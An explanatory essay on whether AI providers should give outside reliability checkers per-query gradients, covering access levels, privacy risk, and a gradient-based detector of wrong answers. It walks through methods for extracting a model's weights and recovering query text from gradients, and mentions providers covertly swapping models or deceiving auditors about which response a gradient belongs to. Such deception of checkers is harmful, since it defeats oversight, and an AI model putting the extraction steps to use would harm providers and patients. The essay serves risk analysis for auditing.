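# Should AI Model Providers Give Outside Reliability Checkers the Gradients for Each Query?

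## What a per-query gradient is and who would receive it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should follow. The companies that run the most capable models, known as providers, mostly keep them on their own machines and send customers only the answers. A reliability checker is a person or organisation, independent of the provider, that tests whether a model or one of its answers can be relied on. Checkers work mainly from the answers, but they might do better if providers also gave them a gradient for every query. A gradient measures how sensitive the model's calculation was to each of its internal numbers.

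Suppose a hospital pays for access to such a model. A doctor pastes in a patient's notes and asks whether to lower the dose of a blood thinner now that the patient's kidneys are failing. The model answers that the dose can stay as it is. The hospital has hired an outside checker to catch bad answers before anyone acts on them. The checker could ask the model the same question ten more times and see whether the answers agree, or look at the probabilities the model assigned to its words, if the provider shows them. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026), an Amazon study that names healthcare among the high-stakes uses, argues that such methods measure only the consequence of a mistake, not the computation that produced it. To examine that computation, the checker asks the provider for the query's gradient.

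### Loss, weights and the two passes

A language model contains billions of fixed numbers, called weights or parameters, which the provider set during training. To process the doctor's question, the model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and sends those lists through a stack of layers that multiply them by the weights. The intermediate values are called activations. The last layer produces the logits, one raw score for every possible next token, and a standard formula converts these into probabilities. This process, from text to probabilities, is called the forward pass. Answering a question requires only repeated forward passes.

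A gradient needs two further ingredients: a target text, and a loss, which is a number for how badly the model predicted that text. Kamat and colleagues use the standard one, the average negative log-probability of the target's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the target text, and $p_1$ through $p_n$ are the probabilities the model gave to each token in turn, given the query and the tokens before it. For a single-token target, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01.

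The backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. For each weight, it computes how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates, with one entry per weight. An entry of 3 means that raising the weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by roughly 0.003.

Developers routinely compute gradients during training, usually averaged over a batch of many texts, and then move the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. A per-query gradient covers only one input, and nobody uses it to change the model. Serving answers involves no backward pass, so the provider would have to run one specially. The extra computation need not be prohibitive. The detector in *Grad Detect* uses one forward and one backward pass per query, while methods that compare repeated answers need between five and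 twenty forward passes.

### The gradient of what?

A query has a gradient only relative to a loss and a target text, and the choice of target changes what the gradient means.

The hospital's checker could take the model's own answer as the target. The gradient then shows how small changes to each weight would make that answer more or less likely. The correct answer would be a more informative target, but a checker who already had it would not need a gradient. Kamat and colleagues instead use two fixed probe texts, for example "Sure" and "Unfortunately", as stand-ins for answering and declining. They compute the loss on those texts whatever the model wrote, so every query is measured against the same targets.

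It also means that their gradient depends on the question and not on the answer. In their experiments that hardly matters, because they ran the models at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token and a given question always gets the same reply. Many commercial services sample their replies with some randomness. Two doctors could ask the same thing and read different answers, one right and one wrong, and the probe gradient would be identical for both. A checker who wants a verdict on one particular answer should notice this before signing a contract. The contract would have to fix the loss, the target text and the part of the model it covers. (Kamat and colleagues take only one weight matrix from each layer.)

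The parameter gradient described so far has one number for each weight. The provider could also continue the backward pass to the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. This produces an input gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each token's representation changed slightly. Researchers have long used input gradients to see which words influenced a prediction. Input gradients also help attackers build adversarial inputs, which are texts that make a model fail or break its rules, because the gradient points in the direction that makes the model do worse.

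A checker may not need either list in full. Kamat and colleagues group questions by whether the model got them right, got them wrong or declined to answer, then average the gradients in each group to get a reference gradient for every layer. For a new query, they measure the cosine similarity between its gradient and each reference, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With 32 layers and three groups, this gives 96 numbers, which a small classifier turns into a prediction. Both the 96 numbers and the prediction are gradient-derived scores.

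The provider can therefore release the raw gradient, release only a score computed from it, or let the checker's code use the gradient where nobody can copy it, such as in a secure enclave (hardware that isolates a computation even from the machine's operator). A score reveals much less than a gradient, but the checker then has to trust that the provider applied the agreed formula to the right query on the right model. Someone also has to build the reference gradients, which takes labelled examples and many backward passes through the provider's own weights.

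### How large it is

For each query, a model with 7 billion weights has a parameter gradient of 7 billion numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, the gradient takes up about 14 gigabytes, the same as the weights at that precision. The doctor's answer might take up two kilobytes. The gradient would take nearly two minutes to arrive over a connection of one gigabit per second, and a hospital that checked a thousand answers a day would accumulate 14 terabytes daily. For a model with a trillion weights, a single gradient is two terabytes.

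Input gradients are far smaller because their size grows with the length of the query, not with the model's parameter count. For a 500-token query and a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, the input gradient has about two million entries and takes up about four megabytes.

For a short query most of the 14 gigabytes is redundant, and the reason bears on privacy. Many of a model's layers do a plain matrix multiplication, $Y = ZW$, where $Z$ holds the layer's input with one row per token and $W$ holds the weights. The gradient for those weights is then

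$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = Z^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y}$$

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov et al., 2026) uses this identity to reconstruct text from gradients. When the query has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions, the large matrix on the left is the product of two much thinner ones. A provider could save most of the bandwidth by sending the thin matrices, but one of them is $Z$, the query as that layer encodes it. The full-size gradient contains much the same information.

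### Black, grey and white boxes

People who write about AI oversight usually sort an outsider's access into three levels, with names borrowed from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, and white-box access covers the weights and all internal values. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies gradients as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and counts logits, log-probabilities and some activations as grey-box. So does *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI.

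Access labels vary across other papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes white-box access as full activations, weights and architecture, and lists gradients separately under "model internals". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how well simulated audits perform with access to outputs, then logits, then the hidden layers one at a time. None of its access levels includes gradients.

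Security researchers classify access by what an attacker knows. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data as well as the model and its parameters (2025). An attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data is grey-box. Under that definition, the hospital's checker could have every weight and gradient and still have only grey-box access if it lacked the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not to the model's internals. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) uses the term for an adversary who knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and has similar data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses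 neither "grey-box" nor "white-box" in its title, and it lists gradient analysis as a separate kind of evaluation.

Because of this inconsistency, a provider that promises "grey-box access" has promised nothing definite about gradients. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access, doesn't settle the matter either. The per-query gradient also fits badly into any three-step scheme, because the hospital's checker would have gradients without the weights. The two are naturally listed together because anyone who holds the weights can compute gradients at will. How well they can be kept separate depends on how much of the weights the gradients reveal.

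### What each party could lose

The weights are the provider's main asset. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes a model easier to reverse-engineer and may even allow an attacker to recover some of its parameters. NIST calls recovering a model's architecture or parameters through queries model extraction, and notes that it is often a step towards stronger attacks on the same model, which an attacker can mount once they know the weights. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of third-party access, including model theft, the bypassing of safety measures, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. Google supported that work, and most of the risks are ones a provider would fear, but the list is fair. Goyal and colleagues observe that companies resist deeper access on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy. Sharing gradients raises both concerns.

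The user in the example is the doctor or the hospital, but the query is about a patient, who has no say in the arrangement. If the gradient reveals the text of the query, it reveals the patient's notes. Withholding the gradient also puts the patient at risk, because the checker may miss an error it would otherwise have caught, and the patient would then get the wrong dose.

Checkers also risk their test questions and their reputations. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often refuse to rule out training on an evaluator's data, and once a model has trained on a set of questions, its performance on them means little. A checker with a set of labelled medical questions for its reference gradients would have to run all of them through the provider's system. The checker's reputation is at risk because the gradient may come from the wrong model. According to Brundage and colleagues, providers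 under heavy load sometimes swap in a weaker or compressed model without telling anyone. A gradient from the substitute would be useless as evidence about the answer the doctor read, and the checker might never find out. A developer could also deceive the checker deliberately by passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Goyal and colleagues made detecting this one of their three test tasks.

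An outside attacker risks little and could gain the query, information about the weights, or a way to construct inputs that make the model fail. The attacker could get the gradients without defeating the provider's security, by breaking into the checker's systems, using the checker's login, or setting up as a checker. A small auditing firm with terabytes of gradients on its disks is probably an easier target than the provider.

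### Watching live answers and testing before release

Evaluators mostly do a different job from the hospital's checker. Hurel and colleagues distinguish pre-deployment evaluation, which evaluators typically run on development versions of a model, from post-deployment evaluation of a model already in service. In both cases the evaluator usually writes the questions. Brundage and colleagues describe today's assessments as one-off snapshots and want to add continuous monitoring, but only of the service's behaviour and changes to its configuration. A checker that requests a gradient for each answer to each doctor is asking for more than such monitoring would require.

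The difference matters most for privacy. An auditor who tests a model before release with invented cases already has the text of every query. A gradient that reveals this text exposes nobody, unless the auditor built the cases from real records. Live monitoring produces gradients from whatever people type, which in a hospital includes names, diagnoses and test results.

Even then, the privacy risk depends on who receives the gradients. The hospital's own checker may be allowed to read the notes, in which case it learns nothing new about the patient from the gradient. The risk arises when the checker should not see the text, as with a contractor who samples many customers' traffic for the provider or a regulator. It can also arise later, if someone stores the gradients as technical diagnostics, outside the rules that protect medical records.

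For the provider, though, the auditor may well be the greater risk, because it can choose the inputs that reveal most about the weights. NIST describes attackers who select their queries this way to make extraction more efficient. A monitor has less control because it has to take the doctors' questions as they come, but it receives a great many of them over a year.

### Two leaks under one name

The term "training-data reconstruction", often used in discussions of gradients and privacy, covers two dangers. Someone could recover the text of a query from its gradient, or could learn what data the provider trained the model on.

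The confusion is understandable because much of the research on leaking gradients concerns collaborative or federated training, in which several parties, such as hospitals, keep their own records and send only gradients to a central server that improves a shared model. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that whoever receives these gradients can recover "the private training data" from them. That phrase is accurate in this setting because the gradients are computed from training data. When a doctor queries a finished model, the gradient is computed from the patient's notes, which the model may never train on. The same technique, known as gradient inversion, would recover those notes but would not directly reveal anything about the training set.

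In the setting that Kalikman and colleagues study, the attacker is the server, which also knows the model's weights. It can run candidate inputs through the layers and test whether the resulting activations fit the gradient it received. The hospital's checker can't do this with only the gradient of a closed model, at least until it learns something about the weights by other means. If the provider built its product on a model with public weights, the checker, or a thief, would be much closer to the server's position.

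Learning about the training set is a separate task with its own methods. The mildest form is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. Even this can do harm. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that a person's record was included reveals the diagnosis. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) do this with gradients in *G-Drift MIA*. They take a candidate text, change the weights by one small step in the direction that raises the loss on it, and measure how the model's logits and internal values change. The attacker must already have the text and be able to alter the weights and run the model again, so a gradient in a file would not be enough. Ranjan and colleagues also tested models that they had first fine-tuned to memorise the texts, which makes the task easier than it would be with an ordinary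 commercial model.

Query recovery exposes the hospital's patient, while training-data leakage exposes the people whose writing or records went into the model. Training-data leakage may also give copyright holders evidence or reveal trade secrets to a competitor. The two leaks need different remedies. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record in the training set, does not protect a patient whose notes were never in that set.

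Both dangers also arise from other kinds of access. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports recovering 20-token prompts exactly from a model's hidden activations, which many taxonomies class as grey-box. The method in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) detects training data in commercial models from their written output alone. A provider that already shares activations with a checker has therefore taken on much of the risk of prompt recovery, and every provider that sells answers carries some risk that its training data will be detected.

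The two dangers become the same if the provider trains its next model on customers' queries, because the patient's notes then become training data. An attacker could look for the notes in the gradient of the original query or, months later, in the behaviour of the new model.

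## Mathematical results on what gradients reveal about a model

A single input gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. The model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. If $x_1$ rises by one, the output rises by $w_1$, whatever the other inputs are, so the gradient of the output with respect to the input is $(w_1, \dots, w_d)$. For example, if a risk score adds 0.03 for each year of a patient's age and subtracts 0.02 for each point of kidney function, its input gradient is (0.03, −0.02) for every patient. Someone without the gradient would need the scores of $d$ suitably varied patients to work out the weights. The parameter gradient of the same model is $x$, so it reveals the patient's data rather than the provider's weights.

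One gradient and one ordinary answer are also enough to recover the weights if the model turns its sum into a probability, as logistic regression does. The input gradient is then the weights multiplied by $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the probability given in the answer. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, note that for images of 784 pixels, recovering the weights from answers alone would take 784 queries. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday argue that access to gradients is neither black-box nor white-box.

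### Two-layer networks

The best-known theorem on the subject covers networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With $h$ hidden neurons, the network is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

where $A_i$ is the list of $d$ weights going into neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight coming out of it. Milli and colleagues assume that every $A_i$ has length 1, that no two of them lie along the same line, and that they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The first two assumptions cost nothing, because anyone can rescale or merge neurons without changing the function. Linear independence is a real restriction, since it rules out networks with more hidden neurons than inputs. The attacker may choose any input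 and sees the exact output and input gradient.

Under these conditions their algorithm finds a function identical to $f$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in $O(h \log \frac{h}{\delta})$ gradient queries, where $O$ means "at most proportional to". This bound does not depend on the number of inputs $d$. With prediction queries, which return only the output, the number needed is at least proportional to $dh$, because the network has $dh + h$ parameters and each prediction supplies one number, while a gradient supplies $d$. For 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs, $dh$ is 100,000 and $h \log h$ is about 460, before constant factors.

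The proof uses the fact that each neuron in a ReLU network switches on or off when the input crosses a flat boundary. Between boundaries the network is linear, and its gradient is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the neurons that are on. The algorithm draws a random line through the space of inputs and compares gradients at points along it. If two points have different gradients, at least one boundary lies between them, and the algorithm keeps halving the interval until it contains only one. Only one neuron switches at that boundary, and the others contribute equally on both sides, so the two gradients differ by $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$. Much of the proof shows that a random line seldom crosses two boundaries too close together to separate, or a boundary too far out to find.

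For example, let $f(x) = 3\max(x_1, 0) - 2\max(x_2, 0)$. The gradient is (3, 0) at the point (1, −1) and (3, −2) at the point (1, 1). The difference, (0, −2), is the second neuron's contribution.

The difference alone does not show which side of the boundary the neuron is on. Milli and colleagues determine this by asking for $2h$ outputs and solving a set of linear equations. The outputs seem unnecessary for this step, although *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023) treats them as necessary. The gradient at any point is a sum over the neurons that are on, and when the vectors are linearly independent, only one combination of them matches it. In the example, the gradient (3, 0) at (1, −1) shows that the second neuron is off there. A provider therefore could not keep the signs secret by withholding the outputs.

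The algorithm chooses its inputs, which the hospital's checker cannot do when it monitors doctors' questions. This limit may not protect the provider either, because *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) shows that exact input gradients at randomly sampled points also identify a two-layer ReLU network, apart from the order of its neurons, given some assumptions about the data.

Milli and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to three layers. In experiments on larger image classifiers, they instead trained a copy to match the gradients, which reproduces a model's accuracy without recovering its weights. Gradients cut the number of queries needed about a thousandfold for a one-layer network, a hundredfold for a small convolutional one, and only tenfold for the much deeper VGG11 and ResNet-18. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, a common way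 to clean up explanations, made practically no difference to the attack.

### The output layer of a language model

For language models, the cleanest result concerns parameter gradients and the last layer. That layer holds a matrix $W$ with one row of $d$ weights for every token in the vocabulary. At each position in the text, the layers below supply a list of $d$ activations called the last hidden state, $h$ (from here on $h$ is this list, not a number of neurons). The logits are $Wh$, and the model converts them into the probabilities $p$. If the loss is $-\log p_{\text{target}}$ for a single target token, the gradient for the matrix is

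$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = (p - y)\,h^\top$$

where $y$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other. In other words, the gradient's row for token $v$ is $h$ multiplied by the single number $p_v - y_v$. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, prove this row by row, as one step of a gradient inversion attack. The steps from this formula to the weights are not a published theorem, but they are short enough to check by hand.

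Suppose the attacker gets two gradients for the same prompt with two different target tokens. The forward pass is the same both times, so $h$ and $p$ are too. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels the terms in $p$ and leaves two non-zero rows, $h$ and $-h$. The attacker can then compare any row of the original gradients with $h$ to get the probability of that row's token.

With a vocabulary of three tokens, $h = (1, 2)$ and $p = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, the gradients for targets 1 and 2 are

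$$G_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & -1.6 \\ 0.5 & 1.0 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 \\ -0.5 & -1.0 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_2 - G_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of the difference is $h$. The second row of $G_1$ is 0.5 times $h$ and the third is 0.3 times $h$, so tokens 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and token 1 has the remaining 0.2.

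The differences between rows of $W$ can be calculated from $h$ and the probabilities. Because the model computes $p$ by exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum, $\ln(p_v/p_1) = (w_v - w_1) \cdot h$, where $w_v$ is the row of $W$ for token $v$. For token 2 the left side is $\ln 2.5$, or 0.916. If $w_2 - w_1 = (a, b)$, then $a + 2b = 0.916$, which is one equation with two unknowns. If a second prompt has $h = (1, 0)$ and $p = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5)$, it gives $a = 0$, so $b = 0.458$. The same two prompts give $w_3 - w_1 = (0.693, -0.144)$.

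In general, $d$ prompts with linearly independent hidden states determine every row relative to the first. The first row stays unknown, because adding the same vector to all the rows changes every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, a copy of the output layer can produce the correct probabilities without the true first row.

For $d = 4{,}096$, the attack takes 4,096 prompts and 8,192 gradients. If the provider also discloses the loss or the target's probability, one gradient per prompt is enough, because the attacker then knows $p_{\text{target}} - 1$ and can divide the target's row by it to get $h$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the attacker recovers a matrix of 131 million weights. The attacker need not store much data. At 16 bits per number, all 8,192 full gradients of a model with 7 billion weights would take up about 115 terabytes,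 but the attack uses only the output layer's part of each gradient. That part is the product of a list of 32,000 numbers and a list of 4,096, and storing just the two lists for each gradient takes about 600 megabytes in total.

A hospital that checks a thousand answers a day would send 4,096 prompts in just over four days. The checker would not have to choose the prompts if their hidden states were varied enough, as those of random prompts usually are. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested six open models and found that the outputs of five filled all the available dimensions, or all but one. GPT-2 Small used only 757 of its 768. Doctors' questions resemble one another more than random text does, so collecting enough varied prompts might take longer. A provider that released a separate gradient for each of the two probe texts in *Grad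 Detect* would supply the two targets, if each text were a single token and the gradients covered the output matrix.

Outputs alone reveal less than gradients do. From complete logits, Carlini and colleagues recover $W$ only up to multiplication by an unknown $d \times d$ matrix, which has about 17 million entries for $d = 4{,}096$. They also prove that no attack on the logits of a standard transformer can recover $W$ exactly. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) finds the same kind of limit for the hidden state, which the output probabilities determine only up to a linear transformation. These limits exist because multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix $S$ and undoing this in the output layer would leave every output unchanged, since $(WS^{-1})(Sh) = Wh$. The parameter gradient, however, would change from $(p-y)h^\top$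 to $(p-y)(Sh)^\top$. A checker can therefore use parameter gradients to distinguish two models that give identical answers to every question.

### Deeper layers

At a single position, the gradient of any weight matrix is again a product of two lists, the layer's input and the sensitivities of the loss to the layer's outputs. In the output layer, the sensitivities are $p - y$, which fixes the scale. In earlier layers, the attacker knows neither list and can't determine their scale from the product alone, because doubling one list and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

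Some layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each neuron's sum. The gradient of a bias is the missing sensitivity, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the layer's input exactly. *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) sets out this argument for a single input.

For a plain stack of layers with biases, the attacker could then find the weights, though this too is a derivation and not a published theorem. The gradients reveal each layer's input and the next layer's input. If the attacker can undo the activation function between them, each query gives one linear equation for every neuron, and $d + 1$ sufficiently varied inputs determine a neuron's $d$ weights and its bias. One gradient covers all the layers at once, so the same 4,097 queries would be enough for a stack of any depth whose layers are 4,096 neurons wide. ReLU complicates this because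 it can't be undone when a neuron is off, and the attacker then learns only that the neuron's sum was not positive.

Deep networks are harder to recover from input gradients, because each gradient combines the effects of every layer. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the Jacobian, a table with one row of input gradients for each output, changes when one neuron in a ReLU network switches on or off. The change is a product of two lists, one that depends on the weights leading into the neuron and one that depends on the neuron's effect on the outputs. The paper's attacker has to estimate the Jacobian from outputs, but a provider that released input gradients for every output would give the attacker the whole table. According to the paper, the information about the neuron's effect on the outputs does not directly strengthen attacks on whole networks.

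Using only a network's outputs, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. Earlier attacks had barely got past the third layer. They assumed a known architecture, unrestricted inputs and 64-bit arithmetic. Two of the problems they had to solve would remain even with exact input gradients. First, a connection from a neuron that is off does not affect the gradient, so the attacker lacks some of the equations needed to find the weights. Second, the attacker may mistake a bend that comes from a deeper layer for one in the layer under attack. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) gives several stages of its attack access to gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers. It cautions that recovering a deep network is not an ordinary regression problem, even with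 numerical outputs.

### What complicates the argument in a transformer

Large language models are transformers, which use attention, a mechanism that lets each position draw on earlier tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a single attention unit, or head, exactly from a number of outputs proportional to $d^2$. The attacker uses inputs of one or two vectors, which reduce the attention formula to one that is easy to invert. The attacker in this proof may submit any vectors, however, while commercial services accept only tokens. Real models also have many heads per layer, and the same paper shows that outputs cannot in general identify the weights of several heads, because different weights can compute the same function. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) studies exact recovery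 with several heads. Parameter gradients might resolve the ambiguity, as they do in the output layer, but none of these papers proves it.

Most gradients are also sums over tokens. If the target is a whole answer, the output layer's gradient adds up one product $(p-y)h^\top$ for each token of the answer. An attacker who can choose the target can subtract the gradients for two answers that differ only in their last token, which cancels all the earlier terms. A monitor that receives gradients only for the model's own answers can't do this and would have to separate the terms of the sum. Below the output layer, attention makes every token of the prompt contribute to the gradient, even when the loss covers a single token. Dividing by the bias gradient then yields only a weighted average of the inputs, as *ARES* (2026) derives for batches of examples. A prompt of one token would avoid this problem,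 but according to Carlini and colleagues many services add a few tokens of their own to each query.

Some models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and score output tokens, so each row of its gradient combines two terms. Shrikanth and colleagues show that the rows for tokens that appear only as targets keep the simple formula. The attacker could still recover $h$ by choosing targets that do not occur in the prompt.

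Normalisation complicates the attack on the layer below the output matrix. Most models rescale the hidden state to a standard size just before that matrix. The result for $W$ still holds, because the $h$ in the derivation is the rescaled state. But rescaling discards the original length, which adds one unknown per prompt to the thousands of equations for the layer below. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. Carlini and colleagues also found that open language models with RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, have no bias terms, so the attacker cannot divide by the bias gradient in those models.

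Rounding limits the accuracy of every step. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a stored number can be off by up to about 0.4%. The attacker can still read off $h$ to that accuracy, but solving thousands of equations together may magnify small errors, so the attacker would want more than the minimum number of prompts to average them out. Recovery of the output layer seems to tolerate rounding. On open models running at 16 bits, Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrix from logits, up to the unknown transformation, with an error hundreds of times smaller than random weights would give. Recovery of deeper layers is more sensitive to rounding if it builds on estimates of other layers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that existing attacks on ReLU networks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks. Abad and colleagues improved the estimates, especially at 32 bits,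 but found that their refinements could make the results worse at lower precision.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The other experts have a gradient of zero for that token, so the attacker learns nothing about their weights from it. If a layer had 128 experts and used eight per token, each expert would process a sixteenth of the tokens on average. Collecting 4,096 single-token observations of every expert would then take at least 65,536 tokens, and more if the router seldom chooses some of them. Routing does not protect the output matrix, which is usually shared by all tokens.

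### Frontier models and released scores

No theorem establishes how hard it would be to recover a whole frontier model from its gradients. Carlini and colleagues list five reasons why the older ReLU attacks do not carry over to commercial language models: these models take tokens as input, use other activation functions, contain attention and normalisation, are orders of magnitude larger, and return outputs of limited precision. Releasing input gradients would remove only the first obstacle, since the attacker would no longer have to estimate gradients by nudging the input. Parameter gradients would help the attacker more because they are separated by layer. Experiments would have to show whether the resulting equations can be solved at that scale, with rounding and sums over tokens. Until then, a provider that has released full gradients for a few thousand queries would be unwise to treat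 its output layer as secret.

There is even less theory for a provider that releases only a few scores. A detector like the one in *Grad Detect* computes 96 numbers per query. If each number gave one equation in the model's weights, recovering a model with 7 billion weights would take at least 73 million queries, or 200 years at a thousand queries a day. This estimate is reassuring but proves little, because an attacker may want only part of the model, and *Extraction meets Distillation* warns against treating the information in one response as a limit on recovery.

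For a linear model, how much the checker learns depends on who sets the formula. The length of the model's input gradient is the same for every query, so a checker that receives only the length learns one number, however many queries it sends. Cosine similarity to a fixed reference adds a second number. But if the checker may supply its own references, $d$ independent ones reveal the direction of the weight vector, and together with the length they give every weight.

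## Experiments on predicting wrong answers from gradients

The hospital's checker should want gradients only if they predict wrong answers better than information that is easier to get. Kamat and colleagues argue most directly that they do. Their detector, Grad Detect, told right answers from wrong ones with 71 to 78% accuracy when given equal numbers of each, and it beat every alternative they tried. But their tables show a smaller advantage than their text describes, and other groups have had mixed results with gradients. All this work concerns single answers, not the audits of whole models that Goyal and colleagues simulated.

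### How Grad Detect works

Grad Detect computes gradients from the loss on a fixed probe text, such as "Sure", not on the model's answer. It uses only one matrix from each layer, the MLP down-projection. Besides attention, a transformer layer contains a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP expands a token's activations into a longer list, and the down-projection shortens it again. Kamat and colleagues chose this matrix because earlier research suggested that MLPs promote particular concepts in the model's output.

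To build the reference gradients, Kamat and colleagues put questions with known answers to each model, and another language model labelled the replies as correct, incorrect or not an answer. (They checked 500 of the labels by hand and found almost no disagreement.) They then averaged the gradients in each group, layer by layer:

$$\bar g_c^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i \in c} g_i^{(l)}$$

Here $g_i^{(l)}$ is the gradient of question $i$ in layer $l$, and $N_c$ is the number of questions in group $c$. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to a single question and keeps what the group has in common. For a new question with gradient $g^{(l)}$, the similarity to each group is

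$$s_c^{(l)} = \frac{g^{(l)} \cdot \bar g_c^{(l)}}{\lVert g^{(l)} \rVert \, \lVert \bar g_c^{(l)} \rVert}$$

Suppose a layer's gradient had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the references were (0, 1) for correct answers and (1, 0) for incorrect ones. Its similarities to them would be 0.8 and 0.6, so the new question would look more like the ones the model answers correctly.

The last step is a classifier, a small transformer that takes the similarities as input in layer order. It can learn that a pattern in layer 28 means more when another appears in layer 31. It trains in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the language model stays unchanged. The choice of probe text hardly matters, as twelve combinations of probe and reference gave accuracies within two points of each other. The choice of reference questions matters more, as accuracy fell by six points when Kamat and colleagues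 built the references only from questions on which the model was uncertain.

### Results and costs

The experiments used eleven open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM3 families. The questions came from four public datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (science exams), PopQA (facts about obscure people and things) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Accuracy at separating correct from incorrect answers ranged from 71.3% to 77.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, and was slightly higher for larger models.

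Grad Detect also predicted whether a model would answer at all, with 94 to 99% accuracy. This is of limited use to the checker, because the doctor can see a refusal on the screen. The high accuracy is also unsurprising, since one of the probe texts is the start of a refusal.

Kamat and colleagues compared Grad Detect with six other methods, on TriviaQA only. Confidence is the highest probability the model gives to a next token. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer was under the model's own probabilities. Self-assessment is the model's response when asked whether it was right. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over five sampled answers, and semantic entropy groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, and is unrelated to the probe texts. The table below gives the range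 over the eleven models. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy (%) | Time per question, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 0.52–0.57 | 49–54 | not reported |
| Perplexity | 0.57–0.63 | 53–60 | not reported |
| Self-consistency | 0.61–0.68 | 57–64 | 225 ms |
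| Activation probe | 0.69–0.77 | 65–71 | not reported |
| Confidence | 0.73–0.79 | 67–73 | 47 ms |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74–0.81 | 69–75 | 450 ms |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.80–0.85 | 72–77 | 68 ms |
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.81–0.86 | 73–78 | 92 ms |

An ordinary forward pass took 45 milliseconds, so the full detector doubled the time. The comparison with sampling may understate Grad Detect's speed advantage, because generating an answer takes a forward pass for every token, and sampling ten long answers takes ten times as many. Grad Detect doesn't use the answer, so its running time doesn't depend on the answer's length.

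The paper's appendix reports much longer processing times. Processing 1,000 questions on a 3-billion-parameter model took two to four hours, or 7 to 14 seconds per question, which is roughly 80 to 160 times the 92 milliseconds in the timing table. The longer time covers both probe texts, which explains only a factor of two. The rest may be time spent storing and moving such large gradients. A provider should measure the cost on its own machines before agreeing to a price.

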